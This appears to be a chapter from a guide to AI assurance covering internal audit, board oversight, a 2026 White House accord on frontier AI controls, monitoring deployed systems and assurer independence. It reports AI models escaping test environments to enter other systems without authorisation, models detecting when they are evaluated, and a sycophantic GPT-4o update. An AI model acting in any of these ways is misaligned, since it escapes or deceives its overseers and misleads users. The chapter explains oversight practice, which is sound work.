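Internal auditors are independent of management because they report to the board and do not run or design what they examine. The Institute of Internal Auditors asks that auditors have unrestricted access to the people, records and data they need, and that no one interfere with how they plan and do their work. In a well-run organisation, the board, not the chief executive, appoints and dismisses the head of internal audit.

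The fraud at WorldCom, an American telecoms company, shows why the reporting line matters. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, began looking into odd accounting entries. She answered day to day to the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, who had directed the fraud and asked her to delay. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and the company soon announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the fraud, so someone inside the company who knows where to look can sometimes do better than an independent firm.

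However, internal auditors are part of the organisation. It pays their salaries, its board decides what they examine, and their reports usually stay within it. If the board is the problem, they have nobody higher to report to. A vendor's internal audit of the triage tool is therefore first-party assurance. The vendor's board can rely on it and an outside assurer can use it to help find weaknesses, but the hospital would need further assurance.

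Internal audit produces an annual plan, working papers, findings, managers' responses and a record of whether managers fixed the faults. Overdue findings deserve particular attention because they show problems that managers knew about but did not fix. Internal audit fails when its plan omits the AI systems, or when auditors who cannot interpret a model evaluation only check that the form is signed.

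In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argued that internal auditors could find weak risk management practices, give the board more accurate information and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also conceded that an audit function adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on auditors who can recognise poor practice. The need for such auditors is a serious limit for AI companies, because few people understand the newest models and most of those who do are building them.

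### A board committee

A board committee completes the structure by giving the risk function and internal audit a place to raise issues that management would prefer not to address. Its evidence is its minutes, the papers it received, the questions it asked and the decisions it followed up.

Omissions from board minutes can also be evidence. In 2015 three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell, an American ice-cream maker. Shareholders sued the directors, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject, and its minutes had no record of directors hearing about the warning signs that had reached management. A year of hospital board minutes with no mention of a tool that ranks every emergency patient would be a similar gap.

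More often, a committee exists but hears a softened account. An engineer reports that the tool fails on patients who speak little English, the manager summarizes this as "some variation across groups", and the board paper has a green light next to "fairness". To counter this, the committee can meet the heads of risk and internal audit without executives in the room. It can also read a few original findings as well as the summaries.

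### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord calls for much of the structure described above at the companies building the most capable models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

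The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its terms. They consist of four layers of "controls and audits", without dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

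| Layer | What the company undertakes | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and stop them hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum has to be |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 | Whether it reports to management or to the board |
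| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what counts as independent, when the work must finish |
| Board committee | To oversee the other layers, receive their reports and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What makes a director independent |

The wording on hacking follows real incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year.

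The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and The News International notes that the consequences of breaking it are unclear. The signatories accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies to having minimum standards in place by 31 January, but says only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The statement lists Elon Musk's SpaceX, whereas the September reports listed xAI.

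The second layer is hard to place in the three lines model. The text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) requires the internal team to ensure that controls are "operating as intended" and that any problems are fixed. Ensuring that problems are fixed is second-line work, but the fourth layer refers to "internal and external auditors", which suggests a third line. A company could satisfy the wording with a compliance team that reports to the executive in charge of launches, which would leave nobody inside the company checking independently of management.

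The phrase "operating as intended" also lets the company decide what its controls are intended to do. If a company's control is to review one in a million of its model's actions, and it does so faithfully, an auditor could report that the control operates as intended. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, as the vendor with an undemanding target showed, but it is at least a published standard that specifies what the management system must contain. The usefulness of the Accord's third layer will depend on the minimum standards due in January, which each company appears free to write for itself. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, which might narrow the differences between companies.

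In December the White House said the auditor's job was to "monitor model safety", while the September text calls for independent assessments of the controls. The difference matters because an outside firm that continuously monitors the models becomes one of the controls, and someone else would then have to check it.

The signatories also did not define the auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, so, as Desai argues, two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Similar doubts apply to the board committee. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so a director who is independent under ordinary stock-exchange rules can still be voted out by the chief executive whose work the committee oversees. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety and security since 2024, with power to delay a release, so at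 least one signatory already largely has what the fourth layer calls for.

The reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The signatories still say the arrangement will give customers and the public confidence.

### Australia's frameworks for government AI

Australian governments began earlier, with their own systems. In March 2022 New South Wales started requiring its agencies to apply the state's *Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework* to projects that use AI. The project team answers questions on community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency and accountability, and rates the risk of harm. The team also names the people responsible for how staff use the AI's output, for the project's results, for the system's technical performance and for the data. Dividing responsibility this way makes sense because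 a data manager cannot answer for what nurses do with a ranking, but someone above these people needs to handle problems that don't clearly belong to any one of them. An expert committee reviews some of the larger and riskier projects.

For the rest, the people who want the project to go ahead fill in the form. The method also reaches only projects whose teams recognise that they are using AI. The public did not have even a rough count of automated systems until March 2024, two years after the self-assessment became compulsory. That month the NSW Ombudsman, an independent watchdog that handles complaints about public bodies, published *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector*. Working with university researchers, the Ombudsman counted 275 automated systems in use or planned across state bodies and local councils. The count includes simple automation as well as AI, and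 the true number is probably higher because the survey was voluntary.

In June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments agreed on a *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*, which drew on the New South Wales model. It applies Australia's eight AI ethics principles to government work and names five "cornerstones" of assurance:

- **Governance:** agencies adapt their existing lines of accountability to AI and bring in people from several disciplines.
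- **Data governance:** they keep data reliable and know where it came from.
- **A risk-based approach:** they assess each use separately and consider an internal or external review body for high-risk uses.
- **Standards:** they follow recognised ones such as ISO/IEC 42001 where practical.
- **Procurement:** contracts set out who is accountable, give the agency access to relevant information and require proof of performance testing.

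Procurement is the cornerstone most relevant to the triage tool. The hospital cannot get the vendor's test records through its own inventory and risk committee, and the best time to negotiate a right to them is before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale. The White House Accord, which concerns developers, has no equivalent to this cornerstone.

The national framework lets each government decide how to carry it out. A federal policy that took effect in September 2024 gave agencies 90 days to name an official accountable for implementing the policy and six months to publish a statement on their use of AI. Outsiders can check these statements, though a statement may show only that the agency met the deadline.

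### Escalation and whistleblowing

All these structures depend on people reporting bad news. Escalation means taking a concern to someone with the power to act on it, usually a manager first, then the risk function, internal audit or the board. Whistleblowing means bypassing that chain by using a confidential internal channel or going to an outsider such as a regulator. A well-run channel keeps a dated log of each concern, who looked into it and what they decided. An empty log may mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts the channel, so an assurer should compare it with the incident records. If the hospital recorded six near misses with the triage tool and no staff raised a concern, distrust of the channel is the more likely explanation.

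An organization can record a concern without acting on it. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran "Robodebt", an automated scheme that calculated welfare debts partly by averaging people's yearly income across fortnights. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found that government lawyers had raised doubts about the legality of this method in 2014. Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance at the department running the scheme, wrote to its head in early 2017 to describe the errors, but the scheme continued for more than two years. The royal commission later found the documents, but nobody able to stop the scheme had acted on them in time.

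Some laws now specify how an internal reporting channel should work. An EU directive of 2019 requires most organisations with 50 or more workers to have one, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. The AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and generally inform its officers and directors every quarter. It may not retaliate against safety staff who take such concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.

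### When staff talk to an outside evaluator

Confidentiality rules can undermine these channels. Suppose the triage tool's vendor dismisses a safety researcher whose job included briefing an outside evaluator. The vendor says the researcher disclosed confidential information, but the researcher says the dismissal was over a warning about missed patients that the vendor did not want the evaluator to hear.

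The two accounts could both be true. A researcher whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people whose views are inconvenient. Any developer has good reasons to restrict some information, since details of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help attackers. The written policy as it stood before the conversations, evidence of how the company treated similar breaches by staff outside safety, and an investigation by people who did not answer to the managers involved would help settle the matter. An outsider has none of these, so a board committee has good reason to examine such a case itself and record why it reached its view.

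Whichever account is right, such a dispute affects the quality of the evidence evaluators get. Evaluators learn a good deal from documents and test results, but they often learn where to look from an employee's unguarded remark. If staff think they could lose their jobs over such a remark, they will stick to the approved documents. California's law does not include outside evaluators on its list of people to whom safety staff may report problems without reprisal. A company that wants its assurer to hear about problems could close this gap by putting in writing what staff may tell the assurer and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

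## Monitoring a system in use and deciding when to check it again

An assurer's conclusion describes a system as it was during the test. The organisation may use the system for years afterwards, so somebody has to keep measuring it and decide when the conclusion no longer holds.

### Why a conclusion goes stale

A system's inputs drift when the cases it receives stop resembling those it was tested on. The COVID-19 pandemic changed the inputs to a widely used model from the software company Epic, though the model itself stayed the same. The model warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the changed mix of patients was setting off false warnings.

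Vendors also change the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the update had done well in automated tests and small trials with users, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. A buyer who uses a model over the internet may receive such an update without installing anything.

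Users also find new purposes for a system. Nurses who trust the triage tool might start using its rankings to decide whom to send home, a use nobody tested. Changes in connected software can do as much damage. If the ambulance service's system stops filling in one field, the triage tool will make more mistakes even though its own version number stays the same.

People's habits also change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on three workshops and 87 papers. One workshop participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in people's behaviour that result from using a system.

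### What to monitor, and who should see it

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but few settled methods for doing it. For a single tool in one hospital, five measures cover most of what needs monitoring.

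| Measure | What a change may mean | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, overall and by patient group | Inputs have drifted, or an update went wrong | The tool's owner and the risk team |
| Share of rankings that nurses overrule | A rise: the tool is worse, or nurses have lost faith in it. A fall: the tool is better, or nurses have stopped checking | The owner and the head of nursing |
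| Complaints | Patients have noticed something that staff have not | The owner, with a regular count to the risk team |
| Incidents and near misses | A control has failed | The risk team and the vendor at once; the board if serious |
| Changes of version, settings or connected software | The assurer's conclusion may no longer apply | The owner beforehand, and the assurer |

The error rate is the most informative measure and often the hardest to get, because somebody has to find out the right answers. The hospital learns within 24 hours whether a patient went to intensive care. A lender may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Until the answers arrive, an organisation can watch the inputs, such as patients' average age or the share of blank fields. A shift in the inputs is an early warning, but it does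 not prove that the rankings have become worse.

Complaints need careful reading. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that pop-up surveys tend to attract only unhappy people, while people who don't know that an AI system was involved have no reason to complain about it. The Australian Department of Finance's guidance on the national framework tells governments to include feedback from those affected in their continuous monitoring. It also tells governments to disclose the use of AI to those people, and getting their feedback depends heavily on that disclosure.

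Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the hospital praised wards for rarely overruling the tool, nurses would overrule it less often, regardless of how well it worked.

Another participant complained that people often didn't know what they were supposed to do about an anomaly. Each measure therefore needs a threshold, a named person and an agreed action. The Australian Department of Finance wants governments to be ready to disengage a system quickly and safely when they cannot resolve a problem. For the hospital, that means nurses have to keep practising triage without the tool.

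### Setting an alarm for a claims-sorting tool

Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds", limits beyond which someone has to review the system. Factories have long set such limits with the control chart, which the statistician Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s. It compares a regular count of faults with a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI tool to decide which claims to pay at once and which to send to a handler. In an assurer's test, the tool sorted 4% of claims wrongly. Each week, staff pick 200 claims at random and sort them again without seeing the tool's answers.

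If the error rate is still 4%, staff should find 8 errors a week on average. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8. Three standard deviations above 8 is 16.3, so the insurer sets the alarm at 17 errors.

If the true error rate doubles to 8%, staff will find an average of 16 errors a week, just under the limit, and the chance of finding 17 or more in any one week is about 43%. The average wait for an alarm is therefore 1 ÷ 0.43, or 2.3 weeks. The insurer has about a one in ten chance of going four weeks without an alarm.

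If staff check only 50 claims a week, they expect 2 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the alarm is set at 7. If the error rate doubles, the count reaches 7 in only about 10% of weeks, so the alarm takes about ten weeks on average. For an insurer handling 1,000 claims a week, the doubled rate means 40 extra mistakes each week, or about 390 before the alarm with this sample and about 90 with the larger one.

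The insurer could shorten the wait by lowering the limit to two standard deviations, at the price of more false alarms.

| Claims rechecked each week | Alarm at | Average wait if the error rate doubles | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 errors | 2.3 weeks | About 6 years |
| 200 | 14 errors | 1.4 weeks | 32 weeks |
| 50 | 7 errors | 9.8 weeks | About 5 years |
| 50 | 5 errors | 2.7 weeks | 20 weeks |

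Lowering the limit makes a large difference for the small sample but little for the large one. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much work an alarm causes. If an alarm means two days of investigation, two or three false ones a year are acceptable. If it means stopping the tool and sorting every claim by hand, staff will soon start finding reasons to dismiss alarms.

The weekly alarm is poor at catching slow deterioration. If the error rate rises from 4% to 5%, the larger sample takes about 42 weeks on average to trigger the alarm. Adding up the counts over a quarter helps. Staff recheck 2,600 claims in that time and expect 104 errors at the 4% rate. A limit of 124 on the quarterly total would catch the rise to 5% about seven times in ten, with a false alarm roughly once in nine years.

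It is also poor at catching a problem that affects a minority of claims. Suppose a tenth of claims are handwritten and the error rate on those triples to 12%. The average weekly count rises only from 8 to 9.6. To notice the increase, the insurer has to recheck extra handwritten claims and chart them separately.

These figures all assume that the 4% was right. If the assurer found 20 errors in 500 claims, the true rate could plausibly have been from 2.6% to 6.1%. At a true rate of 6%, the alarm at 17 would go off about every ten weeks even if nothing had changed. The insurer should therefore use the first few months of monitoring to check the baseline as well as the tool.

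### When to reassess

Rao and colleagues list how often to re-evaluate a system, and what should trigger a re-evaluation, as open questions. Since no settled rule exists, the assurer and the organisation should agree on one before the assurer reports. A sound rule combines regular tests, triggers and an expiry date.

Regular tests are usually annual or quarterly. Suppose the insurer can recheck 2,600 claims a year. An annual test of all 2,600 would almost certainly reveal a doubled error rate, but on average 26 weeks after the rate doubled. Quarterly tests of 650 recent claims would each catch it about 95% of the time, cutting the average wait to about seven weeks. Quarterly testing is therefore much better for catching large changes, even with the same number of claims, which supports AIUC's decision to test its certified agents every quarter.

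Spreading the same claims over the year at 50 a week means a doubled error rate takes longer to detect, about ten weeks, because each week's count starts from zero. But weekly samples would reveal a sudden jump in the error rate, such as to 30%, almost immediately. The best use of a small budget is to sample weekly and assess both the week's count and the running total.

Counting errors finds only the kinds of error that staff know to count, so an outside assurer still has to return now and then with fresh questions. Certain events should bring the assurer back early:

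- a new model version, or a material change of settings or connected software
- a new purpose or a new group of people affected
- a serious incident
- an alarm that the owner cannot explain
- a gap in the monitoring records

A full reassessment for every minor update would be wasteful. The vendor can run the assurer's test on the new version first and call the assurer only if the result falls outside agreed limits. The assurer should keep some test cases secret, or the vendor may end up tuning the tool to the test.

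Under the Omnibus, the European Union exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. A significant change makes them subject to all the duties, including conformity assessment. Reassessment is sensible at that point, but the cost of complying gives vendors a reason to put off improving old systems. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

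An expiry date protects users when nobody notices an event that should trigger a new check. For example, the AI Act sets maximum terms for the certificates that notified bodies issue, and the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates* allows an extension only after a re-assessment. A conclusion about the triage tool could lapse after a year, or sooner if the vendor changes the version or the hospital stops monitoring the tool.

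### Incident logs and the duty to report

An incident log records each occasion when the system caused harm or nearly did. A useful entry gives the time, the version, the input, the system's output, what staff did next and what the investigation found. The original output matters because many AI systems can give different answers to the same input, so rerunning the case may not reproduce the fault. Logs are hard to compare across organisations. Rao and colleagues note that the term "AI incident" has no clear definition and that each public database of incidents uses its own criteria.

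The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a post-market monitoring plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so a notified body examining that documentation can criticise the planned monitoring before the system goes on sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, only three months before the postponed rules begin to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act.

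Providers must also report serious incidents to the national authorities. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, these include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. *Article 73* of the Act sets the deadlines:

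| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days |

The reporting period can start when the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider does not yet know. A hospital that takes a week to tell the provider about a death could leave it three days to report, so the contract should require much faster notice. The provider may submit an incomplete report first and complete it later. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, so patching the fault immediately could break the law.

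If the triage tool is a medical device, the provider must report under *Article 73* only violations of fundamental rights, such as the tool unlawfully ranking one ethnic group lower. The provider reports other harms, such as a death after a missed diagnosis, under the medical-device rules. An assurer who wants the full history has to ask for both sets of reports.

Authorities and observers disagree about when these duties begin. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, apply the postponed dates of December 2027 and August 2028 to incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists monitoring and reporting duties as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. The wording of the Omnibus supports the earlier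 date, because the three sections of the Act it postpones don't contain these duties. But one of those sections contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so an authority might struggle to prove that the duties already apply to a particular vendor.

The Commission's guidance on incidents, which could settle such questions, is also late. It was due by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September, and the final version had still not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* came out in the summer of 2026. Vendors should keep their logs as if the duty already applied, because they cannot reconstruct a missing record later. In the United States, California and Illinois have set their own reporting deadlines for developers of frontier models.

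### Continuous automated assurance

Some organisations would like to replace periodic checks with continuous ones. In a continuous check, software compares data from the live system with the criteria every day or every minute and shows the result on a dashboard. This would cover every version of a tool that changes monthly. It works better for criteria that a computer can calculate, such as an error rate, than for those that need judgement, such as whether nurses still question the tool.

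The main objection is that the responsible party controls the feed. Suppose the claims tool makes 40 errors in 1,000 claims. Handlers take back 50 claims that look odd, 25 of which are errors, and the insurer's software leaves those 50 out of the feed because it classes them as manual work. The dashboard then shows 15 errors in 950 claims, or 1.6%, when the true rate is 4%. Nobody has lied, and the assurer's software has calculated the rate correctly from the data it received.

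A company can also deceive testers deliberately. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software reduced emissions when it detected an official test, and researchers exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring the exhaust on the road. Rao and colleagues note that some AI models can also detect when they are being evaluated. A workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring after so many failures, and others pointed out that organisations have little incentive to report incidents.

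An assurer can make a feed harder to distort, most simply by comparing it with a record kept for another purpose. If the insurer's payment system shows 1,000 claims and the feed has 950, the assurer asks about the other 50. The assurer can also draw a sample directly from the live system, or submit test claims through the channel that customers use. Tamper-evident logs reveal later edits, but not cases that were never logged. Where possible, the outcomes should come from someone other than the vendor, such as the hospital in the triage example, which holds the records of who went to intensive care.

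Privacy limits these methods. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, so it may offer totals instead. The assurer then has to trust the company's figures again, unless it can check the underlying records on the company's premises.

Some regulators can go further than a private assurer such as the insurer's, which has only the access its contract provides. The European Union's Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office inspect companies' premises, appoint independent auditors, and order companies to give access to their systems and keep relevant data. These powers cover only systems in the office's remit, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms and search engines.

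The objection is strong enough that a live feed alone should not count as third-party assurance. Even if an independent firm runs the dashboard, the feed is still first-party evidence. It remains useful as an alarm between visits, and it deserves more weight if the assurer regularly checks it against a sample the assurer took itself. A dashboard should therefore show the date and result of the last check next to today's error rate.

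## Choosing an assurer who is independent and competent

A sample the assurer draws deserves more trust than the vendor's data feed only if the assurer has no reason to be lenient with the vendor and can recognise a fault. Whoever hires an assurer has to check both before relying on its conclusion.

### Five threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code of ethics describes five kinds of pressure on an assurer's judgement, which it calls threats. Calling a situation a threat does not accuse the assurer of giving in to the pressure. Honest people may well resist it, but readers of the report cannot see whether they did.

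Financial dependence is the most familiar threat. Suppose a small testing firm earns 40% of its income from the triage tool's vendor. If it reports that the tool misses more urgent patients than the nurses do, it may lose the contract and have to lay off staff. The usual safeguard is a limit on how much of a firm's income may come from one client. The accountants' code requires extra measures when a listed company or similar client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. A firm needs at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and a new AI assurer may have only two or three. A strict limit therefore favours large, established firms, which may know less about AI.

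An assurer can also depend on a company for access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Taxpayers fund the institute, but a developer that disliked its findings could still withhold the next model. A legal right to test would remove this threat, but it would also make the testers' relationship with the engineers whose help they need more adversarial.

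The second threat is self-review. An assurer who helped write the vendor's test plan will struggle to see what the plan left out. Desai gives the example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped design. The safeguard is to ban assurers from assessing their own work, but the vendor then has to pay a second firm to learn the tool from scratch. Selling advice also gives an assurer more income to protect. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, it paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

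Advocacy means promoting the client's cause. If a patient's family sues the vendor and the assurer testifies that the tool is sound, the assurer will find it awkward to report a year later that it is not. Appearing in the vendor's sales video creates the same problem on a smaller scale. An assurer can refuse all such work for clients it assesses, but courts and legislators then lose some of their best-informed witnesses.

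After four years of visits, an assessor may accept the chief engineer's explanation of an odd result because the chief engineer has always been right before. The standard remedy is to rotate assessors, and American rules make the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years. But a newcomer may need months to understand a complicated system and will miss things in the meantime. A cheaper option is to have someone who has never met the client review the evidence before the report is issued.

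A vendor can intimidate an assurer while staying polite. Suppose the assurer finds that the tool ranks patients who speak little English too low. The vendor disputes the finding, suggests dropping language from the scope and mentions that its lawyers are taking an interest. To resist this, the assurer needs a written scope, a direct line to the hospital's board and a contract that the vendor cannot end without telling the board why. These terms also make it harder for a vendor to get rid of an incompetent assurer. The vendor must also be free to correct real mistakes in a draft. The assurer can allow for this by recording every change the vendor asks for and why the assurer accepted or refused it.

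### Who selects and pays the assurer

Several of these threats are worse when the organisation being assessed chooses and pays the assurer. This arrangement is normal in accountancy. Even where the EU's AI Act requires an outside assessment, the provider can generally choose its notified body.

Letting the client choose the assurer has practical advantages. The client knows what expertise its system calls for and can start quickly, and taxpayers pay nothing. But the client can also hire several assurers and use the report it likes best. Suppose each competent assurer has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a bad tool. If the vendor quietly hires three and shows buyers only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one clears the tool is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A buyer can ask the vendor to list every assessment it commissioned, including those it ended early, but cannot easily check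 the list.

A regulator could choose the assurer instead, and pay it from taxes or a levy. The assurer's next job would then depend on satisfying the regulator. But the regulator would need enough money, expertise and protection from politicians to choose well. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of American federal agencies. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, opposes leaving the work to government testers on the grounds that the necessary tests do not exist yet and competing private firms are more likely to invent them.

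The Federation itself proposes a pooled fund. AI companies would opt in and pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. A company would still bear the cost but could not choose a lenient auditor or threaten to take its business elsewhere. The opt-in weakens the scheme, because a company that expects a bad result can stay out and a large contributor can threaten to leave. A compulsory fee would fix both problems but would probably need a new law.

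An insurer could also choose and pay the assurer. Like AIUC, the insurer would lose money if it overlooked faults in a system it covers. In the 1890s, fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, because electrical fires were costing them money. However, an insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it covers. If its policy covers the hospital's legal liability, the insurer loses nothing when the tool harms a patient who never sues.

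Without waiting for any of these institutions, the hospital could choose the assurer itself and make the vendor pay as a condition of the sale, or share the cost with other hospitals considering the same tool. Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, recommends reusable evidence to cut costs and duplication for buyers and suppliers. A shared assessment suits the triage tool well as long as the hospitals use the same version in much the same way.

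### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from pollution control. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to get yearly emissions audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves.

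The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, leaving the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a backcheck.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks.

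Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Backchecks found that the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing them to suit the client. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. In response, the plants cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

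Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the problem was not simply a shortage of honest or capable people. The regulator had approved the auditors beforehand, but this had not been enough to keep them honest.

The result applies only partly to AI. It supports the idea that an assurer's incentives can distort even a simple measurement, and there is no obvious reason AI assurers would be an exception. It is most relevant to claims that a second team can check by repeating a calculation, such as the triage tool's miss rate or the selection rates in a New York bias audit. A backcheck works much less well for a conclusion like "the developer's safety controls are adequate", because two honest teams might disagree.

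Random assignment is also harder in AI. Any approved auditor in Gujarat could measure dust in a chimney, but an expert in hiring software may not be able to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. A clearinghouse would have to draw at random from a short list of suitable firms, which for some subjects might include only one. The plants also cut pollution under a regulator that could punish them, while a developer that commissions a voluntary report faces no such pressure to act on it.

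The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A government that adopted the pooled fund without the backchecks would be assuming that the fund caused most of the effect. That would be risky, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and nobody checking the work has little reason to make the measurements at all.

### Conditions for evaluators inside AI companies

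The threats take a different form when assurers work inside the company. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for "embedding" outside evaluators, meaning that people from independent organisations would work alongside the companies' own staff. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with third-party evaluation, answered on 18 September with an open letter that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

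- **Independence:** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on the findings. The evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- **Several viewpoints:** each company should embed more than one organisation, and let the evaluators explain where they disagree with each other and with company staff.
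- **Transparency:** evaluators should be able to speak to the board directly and publish their findings, methods and terms. The company may ask for redactions only within a time limit and for listed reasons, such as security and privacy.
- **Protection from retaliation:** the company should not punish unflattering findings, for instance with lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that will survive them.
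- **Access:** evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

These conditions are more specific than what the companies signed in the White House Accord, which followed 11 days later and left independence undefined. They match the five threats fairly well. The rule on other business addresses some financial dependence and self-review, and the fourth condition addresses intimidation.

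The problem of familiarity is the least settled. An evaluator who spends every day with the engineers will learn things that a visitor would not, but may also come to see problems as the engineers do. The letter does not call for rotating evaluators. Its best protection is the second condition, because two organisations working separately are less likely to miss the same problems. Using two organisations roughly doubles the cost and the number of experts needed.

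The letter rules out pay that depends on the findings, but a company could still pay a fixed fee and decline to renew the contract after a harsh report. The letter's call for secure funding addresses this risk but leaves open where the money should come from. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, and one co-founded AIUC, so some of them stand to gain if companies accept the terms. They also know from experience how evaluations go wrong. The Forum has put similar terms into a standard, AEF-1, which it says has had some early adoption.

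### How an assurer can show competence

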